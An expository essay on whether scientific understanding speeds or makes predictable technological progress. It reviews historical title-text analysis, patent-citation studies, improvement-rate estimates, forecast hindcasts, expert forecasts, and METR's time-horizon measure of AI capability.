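Mokyr argued that knowledge of nature and knowledge of techniques began to reinforce each other in the eighteenth century. Koschnick (2026) tested this in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, using the titles of about 286,000 works from 1600 to 1800 and short descriptions of English patents. Publishers of the time summarised each book on its title page, in about 55 words on average, so the titles reveal a good deal about the contents.

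He counted applied physics, astronomy, mathematics, chemistry and encyclopedias as knowledge of nature, and technical manuals, navigation, scientific instruments and patents as knowledge of techniques. Together these fields had about 11,000 titles.

Nobody has citation records for most books of this period, so Koschnick compared their wording instead. A language model turned each title into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for titles on similar subjects. He adapted a model trained mostly on early English texts, because a modern one might not recognise that a "fire engine" was a steam engine. He then calculated two ratios for each title:

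- Its innovativeness is its similarity to titles that appeared in its own field over the next 20 years, divided by its similarity to earlier titles in that field.
- Its borrowing is its similarity to recent titles from the other kind of knowledge, divided by the same figure for comparable recent titles in its own field.

A book on pumps counts as innovative if later technical books resemble it more than earlier ones do. It counts as borrowing from science if it is closer to recent science than similar technical books are.

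Koschnick tested whether titles that borrowed more were also more innovative than others from the same field and year. Before 1720, technical titles that borrowed more from knowledge of nature were less innovative. This relation reversed between 1720 and 1739 and was clearly positive from 1740. By 1760–1779, a technical title with twice the borrowing score was about 10.6% more innovative. Among scientific titles, borrowing technical knowledge was not linked to greater innovativeness until 1740, but by 1760–1779 a title with twice the borrowing score was 8.3% more innovative. These dates fit Mokyr's account well.

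The negative relation before 1720 suggests that an immature theory can be worse than none. Koschnick gives the example of builders who enlarged bridges and ships by scaling every dimension equally, often with disastrous results, before Galileo showed in 1638 that weight grows faster than strength. Some of the early technical titles that borrowed from science described ideas that worked but could not be profitable, such as melting metal with a burning glass.

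Wrong theories could still help if engineers tested them. Early predictions about water wheels were usually mistaken, but disagreements among theorists gave Smeaton and other engineers specific questions to answer with models and measurements. Traditional wheels captured 30–40% of the water's energy, and the improved ones 60–80%. Koschnick found more generally that technical titles gained more from borrowed science when their wording was closer to terms for precise measurement.

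### Checking the text measures

A change in writing style could have made titles look both more innovative and more scientific. Koschnick tested this by repeating the calculation with borrowing from fields that should not have helped engineers or scientists, such as poetry, drama and prophecy. None showed a relation that grew stronger over time. He then tried all 44 remaining subjects in the catalogue, and for 1760–1779 none matched the effect of borrowing between science and technology. If the choice of field made no difference, this would happen about once in 45 tries. He also had a language model rewrite every title in a plainer style, and the main results held.

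The measures are noisy, however. The correlation between a patent's innovativeness score and its citations was only 0.02 for 1720–1799, compared with 0.25 for modern American patents. Random noise would normally hide a relation rather than create one, but it makes the estimated size of the effect less reliable. The score also doesn't measure whether a book was right. One of the 20 highest-scoring titles in applied physics attacks another writer's theories, and it probably scored well because those theories were influential.

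The result for patents alone is based on only 784 patents. It was positive only from 1760, and Koschnick found no significant effect in textiles, a central industry of the Industrial Revolution. He describes his findings as associations, since authors who read widely may also have been more inventive for other reasons. Fellows of the Royal Society, for example, borrowed about 9% more than other technical authors.

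This is the best statistical evidence so far for Mokyr's feedback loop, but it supports the claim about understanding only indirectly. Koschnick's "knowledge of nature" includes facts from encyclopedias as well as explanations, and he measured influence on later writing rather than how fast any machine improved.

### Where a scientific map helps most

For modern inventions, researchers can use patent citations. A patent cites earlier patents and often scientific papers, and later patents may cite it. The number of citations a patent receives roughly measures how useful it was to later inventors.

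Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson used such data in *Science as a Map in Technological Search* (2004) to find out when science helps an inventor. They used earlier patents to judge how tightly an invention's components were linked. If inventors had readily combined a component with many others, they assumed it was easy to fit into a new design, and so loosely linked. They found that patents citing science tended to be more useful mainly when their components were tightly linked.

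Loosely linked components are easier to improve by trial and error, because an inventor can change one and see whether the result is better. When components are tightly linked, a small change may ruin the whole design, and the inventor learns little from the failure about what to try next. Random changes then seldom succeed, as in the model of McNerney and colleagues, so being able to rule out most of the bad designs in advance helps far more than it does with loosely linked components. Inventors may also continue after early failures because science gives them a reason to believe that a solution exists.

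Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones studied a much larger set of inventions in *The Dual Frontier* (2017), which covers 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles. They counted the citations separating each patent from the nearest article. A patent that cites an article directly has a distance of 1, a patent that cites that patent has a distance of 2, and so on. About 61% of patents led back to an article, typically in two to four steps. The patents that cited an article directly tended to receive the most citations.

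This does not prove that the articles made the inventions better. A company that employs scientists probably also has more money and better equipment, and may choose more promising projects. Lawyers add some references only because American applicants must disclose relevant earlier work they know about.

Han and Magee (2017), in *Testing the science/technology relationship by analysis of patent citations of scientific papers*, give another reason for caution. They studied 605,212 patents from 44 technological domains, which cited 395,338 scientific papers. They knew of only one clear case in which a new discovery led more or less directly to a new technology, a sensor for reading hard disks based on a magnetic effect whose discoverers later won a Nobel prize. They allowed that there might be a handful of others. A citation usually means that a paper was relevant to the invention, not that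 the inventor needed it.

The links were also broad. In 2010 the average domain cited papers from 36 of the 176 scientific categories that Han and Magee used. Over the whole period, 124 of the 176 categories were each cited by at least 30% of the domains. This makes it hard to match particular sciences to particular technologies, and a discovery in one field could help many technologies.

### Whether industries near science have more opportunities

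An influential survey seemed to show that industries with strong links to science, such as drugs and chemicals, had more opportunities for new technology than those with weak links, such as pumps and motors. In the early 1980s, researchers at Yale asked research managers in 130 lines of business which sciences mattered to their technology. Alvin Klevorick, Richard Nelson and two colleagues analysed the answers in 1995. Drug companies relied mainly on biology and chemistry, while makers of electronic components drew on almost every science except biology.

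Klevorick and colleagues measured what managers thought about opportunities, which may differ greatly from how fast products improve. The drug industry, for example, stayed close to science for decades while the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell. To find out whether science makes a technology improve faster, researchers also need to measure the improvement.

### Improvement rates for 28 technologies

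Benson and Magee estimated k for 28 technological domains, which together include more than a tenth of American patents. For each domain they chose a measure of performance that buyers care about, such as watts per dollar for solar panels, and collected values from different years. They then fitted the exponential formula only to the values that set a new record.

Electric motors were the slowest domain. Their power per kilogram improved with a k of 0.031, so it doubled about every 22 years. Optical communication was the fastest. The amount of data sent over a given distance per dollar had a k of 0.65, so it doubled about every 13 months. At these rates, a decade of progress would improve electric motors by 36% and optical communication about 670-fold.

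Benson and Magee then selected the patents for each domain by taking those that both the American and the international classification systems had placed in a relevant class. For milling machines, these were American class 409 and international class B23C. Only 67% of the patents selected for electrical communication were relevant.

They compared k with ten features of these patents. The table gives the correlation for each feature and the probability p that a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance.

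| Feature of the domain's patents | r | p |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of citations received within three years | 0.76 | 0.000003 |
| Average date of the patents they cite | 0.72 | 0.00002 |
| Average age of the patents they cite | −0.59 | 0.001 |
| Average year of publication | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| Average number of citations received in total | 0.48 | 0.009 |
| Share of citations received within three years | 0.39 | 0.04 |
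| Share of patents with more than 20 citations | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Number of patents | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Share of references to scientific literature | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Share of references to patents in other domains | 0.11 | 0.57 |

The share of references to scientific literature had no significant relation to k. The correlation was 0.20, so the share could account for only about 4% of the variation in improvement rates. The share ranged from 4% to 84% across domains, so a lack of variety doesn't explain the weak result. Benson and Magee were surprised by this and repeated the test with only the 100 most cited patents in each domain, to exclude irrelevant ones. The correlation fell to −0.03 (p = 0.86).

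Technologies that draw heavily on science do not always improve the fastest. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) lists improvement rates (k) for all 28 domains. Genome sequencing, in which 93% of patents cited scientific or other non-patent literature, had a k of 0.29, while wireless communication had a k of 0.50. Superconductors, a product of advanced physics, had a k of only 0.095, the same as solar panels.

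The number of patents had no significant relation to k either (p = 0.09). This suggests that the fast domains were not simply those where inventors worked hardest, but the question remains fairly open because patents are a crude measure of effort and the p-value is not far above 0.05.

### What the strongest correlation means

The best predictor of k was the average number of citations that a domain's patents received within three years. Benson and Magee suggest that patents with many early citations are important and that inventors use them quickly. They warn against concluding that the citations themselves cause faster improvement.

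Cause and effect could also run the other way. When a field moves quickly, inventors may file many new patents and cite the latest work because older work is out of date. Patents in that field would then receive more early citations even if each invention was no better than those in slower fields.

Hybrid corn allows a partial check, because its patents report how much each new variety yields compared with others. Barry and colleagues examined 70 of these patents and found that those for better-performing varieties received more citations in total, but not more in the first three years. In this field at least, early citations were a poor measure of an invention's quality, though they may be more useful for measuring how fast a field progresses.

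Benson and Magee combined early citations with the average year of publication to predict k:

k = 0.141 × C + 0.0155 × Y − 31.197

Here C is the average number of citations a domain's patents receive within three years, and Y is their average publication year. A typical domain has a C of 2.96 and a Y of 2000.7, which gives a k of 0.23. The formula accounts for 64% of the variation in k across the 28 domains.

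These are the corrected coefficients from *Correction* (Benson and Magee, 2016). The original article rounded 0.0155 to 0.02, which would have given the typical domain an impossible k of about 9. *Correction* also fixed a figure and one misprinted correlation, but did not change the results for scientific citations.

Treating the formula's correlation as a law is also risky. Y rises as inventors file new patents, so the formula predicts that almost every technology will keep speeding up. If the average publication year rose by ten years, k would rise by 0.155, five times the measured rate for electric motors.

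### Predicting rates from the network of patents

Later researchers tried to avoid this problem by comparing patents with others from the same year. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, treated all American patents as a network linked by citations. A patent is central in this network if many chains of citations from later patents to earlier ones pass through it. They found that the best predictor of k was the centrality of the patents that a domain's inventors cited.

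The calculation has several steps:

1. For each patent in a domain, find the patents it cites and measure their average centrality just before its inventors filed it.
2. Compare the result with 1,000 versions of the network that have randomly rearranged citations, since some patents would look central by chance.
3. Rank each patent against others filed in the same year, so that older and newer ones are comparable.
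4. Average the ranks for the domain, and convert this average into a k with an equation fitted to domains whose improvement rates are known.

The idea is that a domain improves quickly when its inventors build on inventions that many lines of technology share. This measure accounted for 64% of the variation in improvement rates across 30 domains, the original 28 plus hybrid corn and permanent magnets. It is not a direct test of science's effect, because the network consists only of patents.

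*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) contains the measured and predicted rates. The table converts some of them into doubling times.

| Domain | Measured k | Predicted k | Measured doubling time (years) | Predicted doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical communication | 0.651 | 0.375 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Memory chips | 0.432 | 0.454 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
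| Computers | 0.330 | 1.020 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Genome sequencing | 0.293 | 0.124 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Solar panels | 0.095 | 0.161 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| Permanent magnets | 0.048 | 0.179 | 14 | 3.9 |
| Electric motors | 0.031 | 0.077 | 22 | 9.0 |
| Hybrid corn | 0.012 | 0.048 | 58 | 14 |

The method usually separates fast domains from slow ones, but it predicts exact rates less reliably. Nine of the 30 predictions were wrong by more than a factor of two. The error for computers becomes very large over a decade, since a k of 0.33 implies a 27-fold improvement and a k of 1.02 implies an almost 27,000-fold improvement.

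Anuraag Singh, Triulzi and Magee then applied the method to almost every technology in the American patent system. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) divides the system into 1,757 domains and estimates how fast each is improving.

Nobody has checked most of these rates against actual performance. The 30 domains used to fit the equation are not a random sample, because researchers chose technologies for which they could find long performance records. Such records are easier to find for technologies with a clear purpose and a measurable output. None of the 30 is a drug or a type of software. Some of the highest estimates, for software and computer networks, exceed 200% a year, more than three times the fastest rate in the 30 domains. The equation may not hold that far outside the range researchers used to fit it.

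Patent data can also change for reasons unrelated to technology. Using patents filed before 2008, Barry and colleagues predicted a k of 0.015 for hybrid corn, close to the rate measured in field tests. When they included later patents, the predictions no longer matched, because companies had changed how they patented new varieties. A forecaster who used only the patents could have mistaken the change in patenting for a change in how fast corn was improving.

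### Why science might help inventions but not rank technologies

Studies of single inventions mostly compare inventions within the same field, while Benson and Magee compared whole fields with each other. Science could help inventors in every field without making the more scientific fields improve faster.

Inventors may use the most science where progress is hardest. Suppose a technology with loosely linked parts improves at a k of 0.30 with little help from science, while one with tightly linked parts would improve at 0.10 without science but improves at 0.15 with it. Science has increased the second technology's rate by half, but anyone comparing the two would see the more scientific technology improving half as fast, and might conclude that science was useless or even harmful.

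Benson and Magee offered a similar explanation, based on Fleming and Sorenson's work. It fits Basnet and Magee's keyword test, in which technologies with more design conflicts tended to improve more slowly. But nobody has tested the explanation directly by checking whether scientific citations predict k among technologies with equally complex designs.

Science may also raise every domain's k without changing how the domains rank, as in Basnet and Magee's model. The broad pattern of citations that Han and Magee found makes this more plausible. If so, an entire economy could depend on science even though scientific citations did not predict which technologies improved fastest.

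A third problem is that references to papers are a poor measure of understanding, and are closer to a measure of how much new science inventors use. Engineers designing an electric motor rely on nineteenth-century theories of electricity and magnetism, which they learned from textbooks and have no reason to cite in a patent. Inventors in a field that scientists are still struggling to explain may cite many recent papers. The share of scientific references could therefore be lower in the field that people understand better.

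Benson and Magee mention Derek Price's related suggestion that science reaches technology mainly through the education of inventors, and only after a long delay. The patents they studied date from 1976 to 2013. If an explanation takes as long to affect an industry as it did in steel, the relevant papers might be decades older than the patents, and citations would miss them.

The measurements of k also have a timing problem. According to Triulzi and Magee, the performance data for aircraft end in 1975, a year before the first patents in the study, and the data for electric power transmission end in 1983. Benson and Magee were therefore comparing some technologies' past progress with their later use of science. This is reasonable only if k stays constant for decades, and the airspeed record shows that it does not always do so.

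Even without these problems, 28 domains would be a small sample. The correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.19 to 0.53. For the 100 most cited patents, the interval is about −0.40 to 0.35. Benson and Magee's results are good evidence that scientific references, unlike early citations, are not a major predictor of k. They do not rule out a modest relation, and they are much weaker evidence about understanding itself.

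### What data would settle the question

Researchers would first need to measure understanding without counting papers. They could, for example, ask engineers to predict from theory what an untried design change would do. Independent experts who did not know how fast the technology had improved could then score the predictions and the reasoning behind them.

Researchers would also need to account for differences in design, ease of testing and research spending, and use a much larger sample. If the true correlation were 0.2, they would need almost 200 independent domains to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 28 domains, they would have that chance only if the true correlation were at least about 0.5. Two domains that share components or methods, such as processors and memory chips, provide less information than two independent ones, so the number required might be even higher.

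Testing whether k rose after engineers gained a usable explanation of a technology would be more informative than comparing different technologies. Researchers would need several decades of data from before and after the explanation, and similar technologies that had no such advance for comparison. They would also have to choose which explanations to study before looking at the results.

Events that cut inventors off from science could help separate cause from effect. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2018) studied how the First World War interrupted scientific contact between countries. After the interruption, scientists who had relied on the latest research from abroad introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents than scientists who had relied on research from home. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between citations and influence.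 To test whether understanding a technology speeds up its progress, researchers would need to check whether a similar interruption also slowed the improvement of products.

None of these studies tests whether science makes progress more predictable. Triulzi and Magee report that exponential curves fit all 30 domains fairly well, accounting for 73% to 99% of the variation in performance. But those figures cannot show which technologies are easiest to forecast, because a steep trend accounts for more of the variation than a shallow one with the same scatter, and a series of record values can never fall. A better test is to hide the later data, extend the earlier trend and measure how far the forecast misses.

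## How well past trends have predicted later improvement

Economists have run thousands of hindcasts, which are forecasts tested against later data that was hidden when they were made, on the costs of chemicals, electronics, energy and household goods. Most trends continued, and the forecast errors grew with time at a fairly regular rate.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond write their version of Moore's law, with its yearly random shocks, as

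y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost and μ is the drift, the average yearly change in y. The drift is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper, so k = −μ. The shock n(t) is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation K, the volatility. If K is 0.15, cost typically ends the year about 15% above or below where the average change would have put it.

Forecasters more often fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost, which implies that cost returns to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, cost has no tendency to return, so a shortage that raises it this year leaves it higher in every later year than it would otherwise have been, unless another shock happens to offset the increase.

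Each hindcast has five steps:

1. Choose a past year and ignore all later data.
2. Average the last m yearly changes in y to estimate the drift. This depends only on the first and last costs, because the ones in between cancel out.
3. Estimate K from how much those m changes differ from one another.
4. Forecast y for τ years ahead by adding τ times the drift to its latest value.
5. Subtract the forecast from the actual value and divide by the estimated K, so that errors for steady and erratic technologies are comparable.

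Farmer and Lafond repeated this for every possible starting year. They mostly used an m of 5, which requires six years of data, because many of their records covered just 15 or 20 years. This gave them 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead.

### How the error grows

A forecast can miss for two reasons. Future shocks will push the cost off its path, and τ independent shocks have a combined variance of τK². The estimated drift will also be slightly wrong. Its variance is K²/m, and the mistake repeats every year, which adds τ²K²/m. The standard error of the forecast is therefore

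K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The two terms inside the root are equal when τ equals m. When τ is larger, the error in the estimated trend contributes more to the forecast error than future shocks do. For a 20-year forecast based on five yearly changes, it contributes four times as much variance.

Suppose K is 0.15 and the forecast is for ten years ahead. If m is 5, the standard error is 0.15 × √30, or 0.82. This is an error in the logarithm of cost, so it corresponds to a factor of exp(0.82), or about 2.3, in the cost itself. Roughly two thirds of outcomes should fall between the forecast cost divided by 2.3 and 2.3 times the forecast cost. If m is 20, the factor is about 1.8.

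These figures are close to those for solar modules, which have a K of 0.15 and get about 10% cheaper each year. The forecast cost after ten years is 37% of the starting cost. The range is 16% to 84% if the trend is estimated from five yearly changes, and 21% to 66% if it is estimated from twenty.

The simple formula is too optimistic, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones. Statisticians call this autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond allowed for it by letting a fraction θ (theta) of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. The standard error then becomes

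K × √(A* / (1 + θ²))

where A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m). With θ at zero, this reduces to the simple formula. A θ of 0.63 matched the actual errors best, and it widens the range in the example by a noticeable amount.

| Yearly changes used (m) | Error factor with independent shocks | Error factor with θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to fit the errors, so the good fit is not fully independent evidence for their model, although this single value did fit the errors at 20 horizons. When θ was estimated separately for each technology, the average was only 0.25, too low to explain the errors. This low average may mean little, because the records are too short to estimate θ well. It could also mean that trends sometimes change and that the higher θ compensates for this.

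The table also assumes that K is known. If K is instead estimated from only five yearly changes, the average squared error is twice what the estimate implies. With twenty changes, it is only about 12% larger than implied.

### What the hindcasts found

The errors grew with the forecasting horizon at about the expected rate. Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for forecasts up to 11 years ahead to predict too much or too little progress. Over longer horizons, costs fell slightly less than the trends implied, but few records were long enough to test this.

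Forecasts also improved as m rose from 4 to 16. If improvement rates had often changed, short records would have produced better forecasts than records going back 16 years. This is fairly good evidence that most rates in the sample were stable over one or two decades, unlike the growth of the airspeed record.

The errors were predictable in size but not always small, so a forecast with accurate odds can still leave a wide range of possible prices. Farmer and Lafond forecast in 2015 that solar modules would continue to get about 10% cheaper each year, which implies a price of about $0.15 a watt in 2030. They also gave a 5% chance that the 2030 price would be higher than the 2013 price of $0.82.

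Trends sometimes break. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of launching payloads into space, finds that the cost has followed Wright's law closely. Since about 2010, however, it has fallen by a larger percentage with each doubling of cumulative payload than it did before. The study's main forecast is that launching a kilogram will cost about $300 in 2040, compared with $3,800 now. This assumes that payloads keep growing at their average rate since 2010. The choice of period is arbitrary, so the study also uses 10- and 30-year averages.

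The sample is less varied than its 53 technologies might suggest, because Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of them as chemicals, a group that includes metals. Technologies with long records also yield many more forecasts than those with short ones. American milk production, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, or about a fifth. The general pattern held when Farmer and Lafond gave every technology equal weight.

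### Fast technologies and large errors

The pattern that Basnet and Magee noted in these data, with larger shocks in faster technologies, is a strong one. A straight line through the 53 technologies gives

K = 0.02 + 0.76k

and accounts for 87% of the variation in K. Five very fast technologies have a large influence on this line, since no other technology in the sample had a k above about 0.12. A fit to the logarithms, which gives those five less influence, still accounts for 73%.

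The table uses Farmer and Lafond's estimates of k and K for some of these technologies. The last two columns give the simple formula's results for a ten-year forecast with m = 20.

| Technology | k | K | Forecast fall in cost | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 4,400-fold | 25 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 330-fold | 3.5 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 150-fold | 2.5 |
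| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 90-fold | 4.4 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 |
| Methanol | 0.08 | 0.14 | 2.2-fold | 1.7 |
| Geothermal electricity | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.6-fold | 1.1 |
| Primary aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.2-fold | 1.4 |

The future cost of a fast-improving technology is therefore harder to predict, but whether it will rise or fall is often easier. If transistors did one standard error worse than forecast, they would still become about 60 times cheaper in a decade. Aluminium would end the decade more expensive than it began if it also did one standard error worse than forecast. Whether fast-improving technologies count as predictable depends on whether the forecaster needs to know the cost itself or only that it will fall a great deal.

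Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relation in advance. They suggest that companies may accept more risk in return for faster progress, or that whatever speeds up improvement also makes it fluctuate more, as in Basnet and Magee's model.

### Forecasting from time or from production

Nagy and colleagues tested how well six formulas predicted the later costs of 62 technologies from earlier data. Three were Moore's law, Wright's law, and Wright's law with a one-year delay. A fourth tied cost to annual production, on the theory that larger factories are cheaper to run. The other two combined cumulative production with either annual production or time.

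Wright's law forecast slightly better than Moore's law, mainly at long horizons. The formula based on annual production did worst at short horizons. The formula that combined cumulative production with time fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. With so few years of data, its extra constant let it fit chance variations that did not recur.

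Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. A forecaster would therefore gain more from knowing why some technologies improve erratically than from knowing whether Moore's or Wright's formula predicts better.

Lafond and colleagues compared Wright's law with Moore's law more closely, using 51 technologies and the same kind of random walk as Farmer and Lafond. Their Wright's law forecasts used actual future production, which a real forecaster would have had to guess, but were still only slightly better. When one law predicted too high a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

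The laws agree so closely because cumulative production grows more steadily than annual production. Suppose that annual production grows by 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Under Lafond and colleagues' approximation, the growth of cumulative production then has a standard deviation of only about 2 percentage points. Because that growth is almost constant, knowing cumulative production adds little to a forecast based on the date alone.

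Someone who expects business to continue as usual can therefore use Moore's law without forecasting production. A government deciding whether to subsidise a technology needs to know whether extra production would make it cheaper, which these hindcasts cannot show.

A forecaster who uses Wright's law has to decide whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning* examines this choice for electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. A company might learn from every electrolyser in the world, or mainly from those of the same type or in the same region. The study finds that these assumptions can lead to substantially different cost projections even when the learning rate is the same.

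### Experts compared with trends

Governments often rely on expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of likely future costs. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Jing Meng and three colleagues used trend models, which were versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, to make forecasts for six energy technologies from various past dates. They then checked these forecasts and the experts' against actual costs in 2019.

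The trend models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' middle estimates were closer to it for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by the Italian climate research centre CMCC. Overconfidence was part of the experts' problem. Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges for costs in 2030 than the models did. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports that past reviews found many expert forecasts inaccurate and often seriously overconfident.

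This is indirect evidence about understanding. The specialists presumably knew far more about how the technologies worked than past costs and production figures could show, yet a formula that used only those figures predicted costs better. Knowing how a solar cell works may not help much in predicting subsidies, factory building or the price of silicon. The specialists may also have known useful things but stated them with too much confidence.

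This test covered only six technologies over at most ten years, and the six results are not independent, because the same climate policies and market changes affected much of the energy industry. Meng and colleagues think those changes explain why both experts and models underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. According to CMCC, Meng and colleagues do not conclude that models generally predict better than experts.

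Wind power costs fell much faster after 2015 than specialists had predicted in a survey that year. By 2020, specialists expected costs in 2050 to be only half what the 2015 survey had predicted, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021). *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic.

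Experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite a study which found that for several decades forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three. Specialists underestimated how far wind costs would fall, but adjusting all expert forecasts for that kind of pessimism would have made the nuclear forecasts worse.

### No measure of understanding

None of these hindcasts tests whether progress is easier to predict in well-understood technologies. Farmer and Lafond used only past costs, and the other studies added production or expert opinion.

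Transistors and memory chips rely on much the same physics and improved at similar rates, but memory chips' volatility was more than 50% higher. Industrial chemicals also differ widely in volatility. Farmer and Lafond give isopropyl alcohol a K of 0.02 and phthalic anhydride a K of 0.15, although chemists can explain how both are made. Differences in understanding seem unlikely to explain these gaps. More plausible causes are changes in raw material prices or in competition between producers, which a better theory of the product would not remove.

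A proper test would need blind expert ratings of how well engineers could explain each technology when each forecast was made. Researchers could then compare volatility and forecast errors between technologies with high and low ratings. They would also have to compare technologies with similar values of k, because technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. Otherwise, well-understood technologies might look less predictable only because they improved faster.

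Work on energy costs has come closest to this, but it looked at design rather than understanding. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much each had to be customised for its site. The researchers then matched these ratings to the rates at which similar technologies had become cheaper. The resulting ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power. Wide ranges would also overlap well, so this figure alone does not show that the forecasts were precise. The result still suggests that experts are more useful when they describe a technology than when they guess its future cost, and it fits the theory that design affects the rate of improvement.

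*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that the predictions in *MIT Technology Review*'s lists of breakthrough technologies did badly. It suggests that the editors probably gave too much weight to new science, and that they might have done better by watching which electronic components were improving rapidly. But it is hard to tell how much of the poor record came from the editors' focus on science and how much from their wish to choose exciting subjects.

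### The technologies missing from the records

People seldom collect decades of data on technologies that failed, so databases of past performance contain too many technologies that sold well and kept getting cheaper. This survivorship bias could make trends look more reliable than they are.

The bias can enter at several points. Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten years of cost and production data, no missing years and a consistent unit. A product that companies abandoned after six years could not qualify. Much of the data also came from published studies of falling costs, and researchers may have chosen to study products whose costs were falling. Lafond and colleagues warn that their data probably have a "strong sample bias" for this reason, and that the same bias almost certainly affected the early studies behind the familiar rule that cost falls by 20% with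 each doubling of production.

Farmer and Lafond also filtered their data, dropping 13 of their 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. The 13 included nuclear electricity, crude oil and gas pipelines. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in the past could not have applied the same filter, because it uses data from after the forecast date.

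Testing forecasts only on technologies that improved can make chance look like a predictable trend. Suppose that 100 technologies have no underlying trend, and their costs move up or down at random each year with a K of 0.10. After ten years, about ten of them will pass Farmer and Lafond's test for improvement by luck, and will seem to have become roughly 5% cheaper each year. If a researcher uses the first half of each of these ten records to forecast the second half, the forecasts will be right on average, because the selection favours records in which costs fell in both halves. After the records end, costs will on average stop falling.

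Luck of this kind cannot explain most of the real trends. If none of the 66 technologies had been improving, about seven would be expected to pass the test, but 53 did. Transistors became about 39% cheaper each year, on average, for almost four decades, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance. The doubtful cases are technologies with short records and slow, noisy improvement, and those that never entered a database.

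Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis 10,000 times, each time removing a random half of the technologies, and the results held. This shows that the results don't come from a small group of technologies. The test cannot correct for survivorship bias, because every random half comes from the same set of surviving technologies.

The bias matters most when somebody uses these results to forecast a young technology. That technology should be compared with all technologies that had improved for a few years, including those that then stalled or disappeared, but the hindcasts mostly describe technologies that continued to improve for at least a decade. Their error ranges are therefore probably too narrow for a new technology, and nobody can say by how much without records of the failures. Collecting them would mean choosing technologies while they were still new and measuring them even after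 companies lost interest.

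## The measured pace of AI and forecasts drawn from it

Forecasters can measure solar power's progress in dollars per watt, but AI has no comparable unit of output. Researchers have mostly measured the best result any model achieves, regardless of cost. By those measures AI has improved very quickly, but the rate depends on the measure and the years included.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. It ranks models by the length of task they can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

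ln(P / (1 − P)) = b × (ln h − ln t)

Here P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b measures how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

Setting P to 80% gives a shorter horizon of h ÷ 4^(1/b), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had roughly this ratio. Its horizon was about 16 hours at 50% success, and Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives 4 hours at 80%.

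A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone, since models usually finish faster. The even chance of success is an approximate average across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

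METR's human testers also start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

### Three periods and three forecasts

In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its estimates using a larger set of 228 tasks and calculated the doubling time over three periods. The table converts each doubling time into k. The last column extends each trend for a year from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

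| Period | Doubling time (days) | k per year | Growth in one year | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 1.3 | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 | 1.9 | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 | 2.8 | 17-fold | 91 hours |

The choice of period alone changes the forecast almost fivefold. The starting point is also uncertain, because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Across that interval, the slowest trend gives a forecast of 10 to 44 hours, and the fastest gives 49 to 208 hours.

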